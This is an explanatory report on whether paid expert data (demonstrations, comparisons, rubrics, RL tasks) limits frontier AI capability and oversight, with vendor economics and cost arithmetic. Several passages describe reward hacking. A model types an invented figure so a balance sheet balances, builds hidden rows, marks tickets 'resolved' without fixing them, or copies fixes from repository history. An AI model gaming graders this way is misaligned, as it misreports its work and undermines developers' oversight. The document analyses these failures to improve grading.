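# Is paid expert human data a real bottleneck on frontier AI capabilities and oversight?

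## What paid expert data is and what it means for it to be a bottleneck

Expert data is training or evaluation material that an AI developer buys from people with professional or academic skill in a field. The buyers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The sellers include doctors, lawyers, programmers and physicists. Most of them work through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages specialists and sells their work to developers. Vendors include Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing.

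People in the trade often say that AI progress depends on this supply. Foody (2026), chief executive of Mercor, which sells expert knowledge, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that as models grow more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". But models can also learn from automatic checks, from practice against themselves and from material that other models write, so it is not obvious that progress would slow much without paid experts. Many of the same specialists also judge what models produce, so a separate question is whether their work gives people a reliable way to notice and correct a model that behaves badly.

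### Training, and what experts sell into it

Building a language model starts with pretraining. The model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous general corpus of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Most of this text already exists, so developers do not need to commission it. A freshly pretrained model can plausibly continue a legal memo, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish a job.

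Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In its simplest form, the model still learns to predict text, but from far fewer and better chosen examples, which show the behavior the developer wants it to imitate.

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that now uses a good deal of computing power, does not need worked examples. The model attempts a task, usually many times. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever the high-scoring attempts did. Someone still has to be able to tell whether the model did the task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and specialist startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers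 have since extended the method to office work such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets.

Experts sell four products into this process. For a lawyer who knows commercial leases, they would look like this:

- A demonstration is a worked example for the model to imitate. The lawyer writes the memo that a good answer would be.
- A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two model outputs is better. The lawyer reads two memos and picks one.
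- A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for grading answers to one task, with so many points for noticing that the notice period has run out and fewer for citing the right clause.
- An RL task is a prompt with a grader, and it runs in an RL environment, the software in which the model acts. The lawyer sets an assignment inside a mock document system and decides what counts as having done it.

One project can include several of these. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each item took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

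Developers and their customers use some expert work only to measure models, not to train them. Mercor lists a benchmark that attorneys built with the legal software company Harvey. The benchmark has 1,749 tasks from 24 practice areas and grades finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 27.4 percent on it. Such a low score on ordinary professional work helps explain why developers keep buying expert data.

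### From cents per task to dollars per hour

The older way of buying human judgment was much cheaper. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Kauffman (2026), who once relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it had more than 500,000 workers signed up at one time. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* describes them tagging photos, transcribing speech and filling in surveys, typically for a few cents per task. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close the service on September 30. The notice gave no reason beyond "an assessment", so the closure is weak evidence about demand for simple labelling in general. TechRadar, citing CNBC, reports that a workers' organizer said Amazon had seemed to spend less on upkeep just as newer competitors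 arrived, and it names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among those competitors.

Buyers came to need a different kind of judgment. 凤凰网 reported in October 2026 that, a little over a year earlier, the industry had grown more worried that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a program can automatically check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers set about making tests and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work consists of. They needed professionals because someone who earns cents for tagging photos usually cannot say what is wrong with a discounted cash flow model.

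The new workforce is smaller and far better paid. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Three months earlier, *When you go from $2 million a month*, by Mercor engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), gave a figure of over $2 million a day for more than 30,000 contractors active each week. Either hours and rates rose steeply over the summer or one of these round numbers was out of date.

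Mercor puts its average contracted rate at $90 an hour. If that is also the average over hours actually worked, $4 million a day buys about 311,000 hours a week, or some ten hours for each contractor. For most contractors this is a side job. Measured in hours, the whole workforce of a leading vendor is equivalent to roughly 8,000 people working full time, about the staff of a large hospital.

Advertised rates run well above the average. Recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At the lower end, the advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor was for copywriting work from $45 an hour. Experts make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform that also serves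 this market, according to PYMNTS.

Mercor's revenue is harder to interpret than its payouts. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reported Foody's announcement that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June 2026. An annualized figure projects a recent period's revenue over a whole year, and Mercor was growing fast. Financial documents behind The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put actual gross revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of it came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Gross revenue also includes the experts' pay, which The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* puts at 60 to 70 percent of what Mercor bills. That leaves the company $600 million to $800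 million a year at the June rate.

Like Mercor, Handshake has grown quickly. The Information also reported that the company, which began as a job site for college graduates, had reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from AI training. That was up from $550 million in January and from no more than $10 million one year before the report.

### Three senses of "bottleneck"

Fast-growing sales show that developers find expert data worth its price, but not that it is a bottleneck, partly because "bottleneck" can refer to three separate claims.

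Expert data is a *major cost* if it takes up a large share of what a developer spends on improving models. It is a *high-return input* if a little more of it, with everything else held fixed, would speed up progress a lot. It is a *hard limit* if progress would stop at some point without more of it because nothing else can replace it.

Let H be the quantity of expert data, C the quantity of computing power, and f(H, C) the rate of progress they produce together. The major-cost claim concerns the share of total spending that goes to H, which depends on its price as well as its quantity. The high-return claim concerns the elasticity of f with respect to H, which is the percentage by which f rises when H rises by one percent. The hard-limit claim is that for a fixed H, f falls to zero once the model has learned all it can from that data, however large C becomes and whatever else the developer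 tries.

Suppose a developer wants a model that fills in tax returns. It pays accountants $3 million for 3,000 practice returns and spends $1 million on the computing to train on them. The accountants' work is a major cost, at three quarters of the total. But the trained model gets 98 percent of new returns right, and another 3,000 examples would barely improve its accuracy, so the work is no longer a high-return input. It is not a hard limit either, because ordinary tax software can calculate correct totals for as many imaginary households as the developer needs.

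The answer would be the opposite if the grader had been giving full marks to tax returns that leave out foreign income, making the 98 percent too high. One accountant could spot this in a day, for $720 at Mercor's average rate. That day's work would bring an enormous benefit at a negligible cost, but it still wouldn't be a hard limit, because a second program might have caught the same fault.

If a developer could buy as much as it liked of two inputs at steady prices, it would shift money between them until the last dollar spent on each bought the same progress. The ratio of the inputs' elasticities, meaning the percentage gain in progress from one percent more of each, would then equal the ratio of their budgets. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion or more that Anthropic had discussed spending on RL environments over a year with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research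 computing in 2026. Taken at face value, these figures would imply that one percent more environments contributes about a nineteenth as much to progress as one percent more computing.

The inference is shaky because the two figures belong to different companies and because it assumes that a developer who wants more good tasks can order them. One founder of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that the limit on the firm's revenue is the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers require. When buyers cannot get all the tasks they want at the going price, an extra one may be worth much more to them than it costs, so a small budget line is weak evidence of how important the tasks are.

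In that case, people with credentials are probably not scarce. Riley puts Mercor's network at more than 5 million experts, so if some 30,000 are active in a given week, well over 99 percent are idle. Registering is easy, and many of the 5 million may be no good at the work. But another founder in the same set of interviews said that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that managing them and controlling quality is. So when Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, they are best read as describing a high-return input, which is well short of a hard limit. They argue that without varied, well-made tasks, a developer that adds computing power risks wasting much of it. That is a serious claim, although several of the people behind it make their living from selling environments.

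### Capability and oversight

So far, expert data has mattered only as a way to make models better at tasks. For that purpose, it has no added value just because it comes from humans. If training with a program's checks or another model's grades makes a model as good at preparing tax returns as training on accountants' examples did, the developer can stop using accountants without losing capability.

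A substitute for expert data has to meet a higher standard for oversight than for capabilities. An oversight signal is a human judgment, or a score derived from one, that people use to detect or correct bad behavior in a model. The signal is useful only if it tracks what informed people would endorse after examining the case carefully. A substitute can improve a model's skill without meeting that standard.

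Even in coding, which has the best automatic checks, a passing result can mislead. A common RL task gives the model a code repository with a bug and rewards it when the tests pass. Researchers told Barber and Denain about two problems with this. Many different fixes will pass the tests, and some are worse engineering than others. The model may also find the real programmers' fix in the repository's later history and copy it. Such tests have still taught models a great deal about programming, but an elegant fix, a clumsy one and a copied one all get the same score, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

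Replacing the program with a model as grader does not remove the difficulty. A grader trained to imitate lawyers' judgments might share one error about leases with the model it grades. Training can still improve the memos on average, since the grader is right about most things. But the grader gives the shared error high marks, so each round of training reinforces it.

The three senses of bottleneck therefore apply differently to oversight. Its share of the budget hardly matters, since a few hundred careful judgments might expose a fault in a model, even though they would be far too few to teach it a skill. The most important question is whether there is a hard limit, meaning that nothing can replace the judgment of informed people for checking a model.

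Buying judgments from experts does not settle that either, because a paid expert can be wrong, rushed, or uninformed about the project. 凤凰网 reports that managers on Katya's project called the buyer only "the client", and that nobody told Katya whose model the work would train or what the project was for. Someone in that position can write a good answer and explain why it is good, but cannot know what the model does with it.

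## How an expert's work becomes a training signal

Before an expert's work can change a model's weights, the training algorithm has to turn it into numbers. This conversion loses some of what the expert knows, and how much it loses depends on which of the four products the developer bought.

### Demonstrations

Training on a lawyer's memo works as pretraining does, by making each next token (a word or piece of a word) more likely. This is imitation by maximum likelihood, and it minimizes a quantity known as the loss:

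loss = − Σ log P(next token | the assignment and the memo so far)

The sum has one term for every token in the memo. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the model learns most where it gave the lawyer's wording a low probability.

The training loss measures how unlikely the model found each word of a demonstration, which is a poor guide to how much the word matters. A harmless change, such as writing "therefore" instead of "so", can add as much to the loss as a serious mistake, such as giving a notice period as sixty days instead of thirty. Loss and human judgments of quality diverged when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork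 and Scale AI and trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. After one pass through the data, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but more passes, up to sixteen in all, still improved the ratings people gave its answers.

A demonstration also shows one good way to do the job, but not what is wrong with the model's own memos. It takes as much expert time as the job itself. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), finance professionals built ten spreadsheet models of real companies, such as a valuation or a plan for a debt-funded takeover. Each took an average of 18.3 hours, so a single example to imitate would take more than two working days.

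Developers still train models on demonstrations. People Barber and Denain interviewed said the method suits jobs where a good run is fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build, because a model can learn from one good run. Trailing developers also like it because large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) is difficult to set up. Demonstrations don't have to come from people, and developers also use a model's own successful attempts at RL tasks.

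### Preference comparisons

Judging an answer usually takes less time than writing one. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these to fit a reward model, which gives any output a a score r(a). The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

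If the two scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers response a is 50 percent. If a scores one point higher, the probability is 73 percent, and if it scores three points higher, 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

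The fitted reward model can then score outputs that nobody has read. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the model answered 31,000 prompts for which OpenAI had collected no human labels, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers with high scores. Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

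Those contractors agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. The reward model predicted their choices 72 percent of the time, which made it about as good a guide to one contractor's taste as another contractor would have been. That is impressive, but reinforcement learning hunts for whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had only imitated demonstrations:

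reward = r(answer) − β log [P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)]

A larger β makes it harder for the new model to favor answers the old one would rarely have given. This limits both the damage from a bad reward model and how much the new model can learn from a good one.

A comparison also leaves out the expert's reasons. If a lawyer picks the longer of two memos because it points out an expired notice period, the data don't show whether the lawyer chose it for that point or for its length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting and annotators' biases among the superficial features that reward models tend to pick up. Comparisons also save less time when the professional work is long. The finance professionals in *FrontierFinance* needed more than two and a half hours to grade one spreadsheet.

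### Rubrics

A rubric puts the reasons in writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric-based evaluation by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites the medical benchmark HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each. For the finance benchmark *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers on 100 typical assignments for junior staff, most of which needed over 100 criteria. Each criterion is pass or fail and has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical).

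As a simplified example, suppose a banker wants a spreadsheet that values a company by forecasting its cash flows, and writes five criteria with those weights. A grader model opens two attempts and judges each one on every criterion separately.

| Criterion | Weight | Spreadsheet A | Spreadsheet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past revenue and costs match the company's filings | 10 | pass | pass |
| The balance sheet balances in every forecast year | 10 | fail | pass |
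| The discount rate follows from stated assumptions | 5 | pass | pass |
| The sensitivity table updates when an assumption changes | 3 | fail | fail |
| Inputs and formulas have different colors | 1 | pass | fail |
| Points | 29 | 16 | 25 |

The score is the total weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight of all the criteria, so A gets 16/29, or 0.55, and B gets 25/29, or 0.86. That ranking is sensible, since a balance sheet that doesn't balance is a much worse fault than missing colors.

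Now suppose the model learns to type an invented figure under "other assets" in spreadsheet A so that the two sides match. The balance sheet now balances, so A gets the 10 points and its score rises to 26/29, or 0.90, which is higher than the honestly built spreadsheet's score. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job that the score is meant to measure. The models that Krumdick and colleagues tested often balanced a balance sheet with implausible made-up values, and one built about 88 hidden rows in white type to imitate a table that the spreadsheet program can produce by itself. The banker can fix the criterion by requiring the sheet to balance through linked formulas, with no typed-in balancing figure, but only after thinking of the trick or catching it. *FrontierFinance* also rejects any spreadsheet that consists only of fixed numbers before scoring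 starts.

The grader can fail too. Krumdick and colleagues had experts mark spreadsheets for ten tasks and compared the results with marks from a grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the grader had only a rough scale written by a non-specialist, its marks correlated with the experts' at 0.20. With the experts' rubric, the correlation rose to 0.62, though the grader's marks were still too high. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the size of the gap suggests that much of a grader's accuracy at this kind of work comes from the rubric.

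Checking the grader on every criterion of every rubric is hardly practical. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) instead uses one rubric for all financial models, with 129 criteria, 93 of which apply to every task. Finance experts therefore write each criterion once, and the benchmark's developers can test the grader on it properly. This probably works because financial models resemble one another. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, a short list of generic criteria, such as whether the response was concise, did worse than a rubric for each question. They also got slightly better results when the grader gave one overall mark based on the whole rubric than when they added up weights, but an overall mark can't be traced to particular criteria.

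### RL tasks

A common way to turn scores into changes in the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and later, according to *OR Else* (2026), used at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. The algorithm treats the model's attempts at one task as a group and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

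If an attempt's advantage is positive, the algorithm makes every token in it more likely. If it is negative, the tokens become less likely.

In a group of only the two spreadsheets, with 16 and 25 points, the mean is 20.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so A's advantage is −1 and B's is +1. With the invented figure, the points are 26 and 25, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes A's one-point lead count as much as B's nine-point lead did. This effect is weaker in larger groups but doesn't disappear. A single badly worded criterion can therefore reverse, not just weaken, what the model learns from the task.

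Many tasks have a simpler grader that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If one attempt out of 64 passes, its advantage is 7.9 and each failure's is −0.13, so the algorithm strongly reinforces the one success. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the mean of 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but the software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is exactly 0. The model then learns nothing from the 64 attempts the developer paid for. The same happens if all 64 pass.

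Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact. If k of G attempts pass, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all or none do. For a task with pass rate p, the chance of a unanimous group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a 2 percent pass rate and 64 attempts, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.98^64, so about 27 percent of groups contain no success. With eight attempts the share would be 85 percent, and with 128 it would be under 8 percent. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates.

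Rubrics ease this problem because they give partial credit. A hundred spreadsheets can all be unfit to show a client and still get different scores, so the model can learn from the least bad of them. But if the attempts are equally bad and the grader's scores differ only by chance, the formula scales up that noise until it is as large as a real difference in quality would be.

### Making and checking a task

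All this determines what a good task looks like, and so what experts spend their hours on. Software engineers usually build the environment. According to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), the specialists design the tasks, write expected solutions, specify the reward and sometimes grade attempts. Bankers, consultants and lawyers first filled 33 simulated workspaces with the files of an invented project for *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of practice tasks from Mercor, and then wrote 480 tasks that use those files. Mercor's Foody says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that lawyers from large firms start from a real project and outline every email and document in it, while models help fill in the text.

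The most detailed account of what happens next comes from interviews with 18 people that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. Several of them wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Below that, most of the computing goes to sets of attempts that all fail. Foody's stricter rule of thumb is that the model should fail on a first try but succeed once or twice in 16.

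A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is too hard for the model or that it is impossible. To find out which, a second expert can do a blind solve, trying the task without seeing the answer. If that expert succeeds, the task is possible and the expected answer is probably right. If the expected answer is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer and can earn its reward only by repeating the mistake or gaming the grader. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites FrontierMath, a benchmark where about a third of the official solutions contained an error even though expert mathematicians had reviewed the problems.

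Buyers also want a spread of difficulty. One person described a mix of tasks that the model passes 0, 5 and 30 percent of the time, because the ones that look impossible come within reach as training goes on. Once the model passes a task about 70 percent of the time, the developer may drop it, probably because there is little left to gain and the same computing could go to something the model still can't do. The strength of the training updates doesn't explain this alone, since by Bay and Yearick's formula a task at 70 percent produces updates about three times as strong as one at 2 percent.

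Interviewees worried most about reward hacking. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". In each iteration, someone runs the model, reads what it did, finds the trick that earned the points, and changes the task or the grader. In Mercor's version, which Foody described to Sequoia Capital, the company scores ten attempts by the model the customer wants to improve, then uses people and automated checks to see whether the scores match real quality.

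Faults in the surrounding software can do just as much harm. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, describes a mock sales system that shows records that are minutes out of date. A model that acts sensibly on the old records loses points and learns to avoid the proper procedure. In another example, the grader rewards a customer support agent when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so the agent learns to click "resolve" without fixing the customer's problem. Auriel W advises developers to repair the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes more than 5 percent of attempts to fail.

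This work has to be done again as models improve, because a new model may be able to fool a grader that last year's model could not. Barber and Denain noted in January that models had become better at not gaming graders over the previous year. But in September, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited evidence that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways.

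In programming, much of the checking needs no paid expert. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that starts from 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to public software projects. It keeps a change as a task only if at least one test fails before the programmers' fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain, about 5 percent of the original changes. Discarding the rest is acceptable because programmers wrote them for other reasons. Law firms and banks don't publish archives of finished work with tests attached, so in those fields someone has to write the tests and someone else has to check them.

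This explains why people in the trade find it harder to manage experts than to recruit them. One researcher at a young AI company, who unlike the vendors has no quality control to sell, told Barber and Denain that it is hard to find people who can oversee the work. These overseers have to keep contractors motivated, make sure they aren't handing the job to a language model, and confirm that somebody has verified each task.

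### From writing answers to writing tests

Hiring already reflects the change. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, Mercor interviewed candidates with years of experience in their field, then paid the promising ones to take a one- to two-hour test of how well they wrote prompts and rubrics. Scale AI reports that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments.

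An experiment by Gunjal and colleagues shows why developers would want this. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 20.4 percent after training to imitate experts' answers and 34.8 percent after reinforcement learning against physicians' rubrics. HealthBench itself grades with physicians' rubrics, which favors a model trained on them. But the model also reached 31.7 percent when a grader simply compared each attempt with a reference answer, so most of the gain seems to come from grading the model's own attempts instead of having it imitate answers. Rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

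Grading with a rubric and a grader model can save a great deal of expert time. Krumdick and colleagues report spending about 27.5 hours to design and build the material for each type of financial model, which covers five tasks. If a developer ran 64 attempts at each task, experts would need 800 hours to grade the 320 resulting spreadsheets by hand, at two and a half hours each. With the rubric and grader model, the developer gets nearly twelve graded attempts for each of the 27.5 hours, whereas an expert writing demonstrations produces about a twentieth of an example per hour. The real number of attempts per expert hour is lower, because the 27.5 hours exclude later review and any work to make the grading harder to trick, but it rises each time the developer reuses the tasks on another model.

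Reward models provided some of this saving before rubrics did. InstructGPT's reward model let 40 contractors influence answers that none of them read. But a reward model needs thousands of comparisons to be useful, while a rubric can be used for grading as soon as an expert has written it. A colleague can also read the rubric and object to it.

Mistakes in grading criteria multiply in the same way. An accountant who gets one demonstration wrong spoils one example among thousands. But if the accountant writes a criterion that an invented number can satisfy, the algorithm rewards every attempt that invents the number, and the model may start inventing numbers in work that no accountant has graded. So developers most need people who can foresee how a model will go wrong, and there may be far fewer of them than there are good accountants.

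Developers may not buy fewer expert hours even if each attempt needs fewer, because a task loses most of its value once the model can usually do it, and the next one has to be harder. The assignments in *BankerToolBench* took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. Foody told Sequoia Capital that developers now need to start building tasks that would take a person 100 hours, or even 1,000. A blind solve would occupy a second expert for at least two and a half weeks on a 100-hour task and about half a year on a 1,000-hour task.

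## What human data costs and how much data improves models

Some researchers have concluded from the high cost of expert tasks that human data, more than computing power, will limit AI progress. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that human data cost 3.1 times as much in 2024 as the computing for that year's leading models. They expect human data to become "the bottleneck for AI progress" if the trends continue. Their ratio depends heavily on what they count as data and computing costs, and newer figures suggest the opposite.

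### Human data against computing

Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenues of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared the total with the publicly reported computing costs of top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

Those computing costs cover only each model's final training run and exclude earlier research, such as trial runs and failed ideas. If a developer spends k dollars on research computing for every dollar on final runs, the ratio of human data costs to computing costs falls to 3.1 / (1 + k). The two cost the same at k = 2.1, and human data costs about a third as much as computing at k = 9.

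The ratio compares a whole year's spending on data with a fraction of the year's spending on computing. Vendors' revenue covers everything their customers bought that year, including data that developers tried and threw away and purchases by companies that built none of the models on the list. The computing figure, however, leaves out research. One reason to exclude research is that a developer that already knew how to train the model could repeat the final run without it, but that developer wouldn't have to buy the data again either.

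Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold, and that Mercor accounts for much of the growth in labelling costs. The 88-fold figure almost certainly doesn't measure growth in total spending, because Mercor's rise from $1 million to $100 million a year adds only $99 million to a market in which Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024. Mercor can account for much of the growth only if 88 is something like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which gives a tiny firm's hundredfold growth the same weight as a big firm's doubling.

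Their two case studies have a different weakness. Training the Chinese reasoning model MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang assume $100 per example, which puts the data at $14 million, or 28 times the computing. But MiniMax published no labelling costs, and people may not have labelled the examples at all, so the ratio mostly reflects the assumed price. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example, or if people had labelled one example in 28 at $100 and the rest had been free.

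The other case is SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 annotated examples cost $60,000 and its computing cost $360, a ratio of 167. The $360 can only cover extra training for an existing model, because pretraining one capable enough for this work costs far more. A company that builds a narrow tool on a free model may well spend more on human data than on computing, but a frontier developer also has to pay for the underlying model.

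Newer totals for the whole market are larger, but computing budgets have grown too. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue puts spending across all data vendors at about $7 billion a year, excluding developers' in-house work, and expects more than $100 billion by 2030. The post doesn't explain how it arrived at $7 billion, but the figure is believable. Mercor and Handshake together have annualized revenue of about $3 billion. Surge AI's revenue has passed $1 billion, according to Epoch AI, and Scale AI's is probably similar. That leaves around $2 billion for Turing and the many smaller firms.

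OpenAI alone expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Even if OpenAI bought all the data that vendors sold, it would spend only 37 percent as much on data as on training. Other developers buy most of that data and also have large computing budgets, so the ratio for the industry must be far lower.

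Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025. This figure presumably includes salaries and is separate from the training forecast for 2026, which happens to be the same amount. If training cost about the $9 billion that OpenAI expected, about $10 billion remained for staff, data and everything else, so human data can't have cost OpenAI three times as much as training.

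The January comparison set Anthropic's planned spending on RL environments against OpenAI's spending on computing, so it mixed two companies. Anthropic has since filed to go public, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's own expense for the first half of 2026. The $1 billion a year that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments is $500 million per half-year, which equals just under 6 percent of that expense. The percentage is probably higher relative to research computing alone, because some of the $8.9 billion presumably pays for running Claude for customers. If half of it does, spending on environments equals 11 percent of the rest. Anthropic also buys other human data, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on data of all kinds in the billions.

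Expert data is therefore a large expense for the biggest developers, but well below their largest. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, which would be about a fourteenth of willdepue's total.

### Why a small share can still matter

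A developer's data bill can understate how much it depends on the data, because vendors can sell the same task more than once. Two founders of environment startups told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A developer that accepts a non-exclusive deal saves most of the price and its model learns just as much from the task, but the developer gives up an advantage over its rivals. Developers can't share computing this way, because a chip running one company's training can't run another's at the same time.

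Spending can also rise without buying more expert work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, reports that Mercor's gross margin was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay. Mercor expects its margin to reach 56 percent by 2030. At most $44 of every $100 that a customer pays would then reach the experts, down from about $67 now, so customers would have to spend about 50 percent more to buy the same amount of work at the same rates of pay.

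But developers most need to know how easily computing can replace expert data. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If expert data becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, developers use σ percent more computing per unit of data. They need the two in almost fixed proportions when σ is close to zero, and can easily swap one for the other when it is large.

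A standard formula shows why the budget share doesn't reveal σ. Take H (expert data) and C (computing) as before, and set both to 1 at today's levels. Suppose expert data takes 5 percent of the combined budget, and the developer has balanced its spending so that the last dollar on each input buys the same progress. Then

progress = [0.05 × H^ρ + 0.95 × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table gives the rate of progress, as a percentage of today's, if the developer loses some of its expert data but keeps the same amount of computing.

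| Expert data remaining | Progress if σ = 0.5 | Progress if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 95 | 97 |
| 10% | 69 | 93 |
| 1% | 17 | 91 |
| None | 0 | 90 |

A developer that lost half its expert data would have trouble telling the two cases apart. If it lost all of it, progress would fall by a tenth in one case and stop in the other. The budget share is 5 percent in both, so it is some guide to the effect of small changes but almost no evidence of whether expert data is a hard limit.

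Trends in spending give a hint about σ. If σ is below 1, data's share of the budget rises as computing becomes cheaper relative to data, because the developer needs more data to make use of the extra computing. Vendors' sales have grown very fast. Handshake's rose about a hundredfold in a year, while OpenAI expected its training budget to roughly double. But Handshake may have taken customers from older vendors, so its growth may exaggerate the market's. Developers also began applying reinforcement learning to office work during this period, and a new use for expert tasks would raise sales whatever σ was.

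### How much to spend on a task

Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments, argues that data and compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) starts from the cost of letting a model attempt a task.

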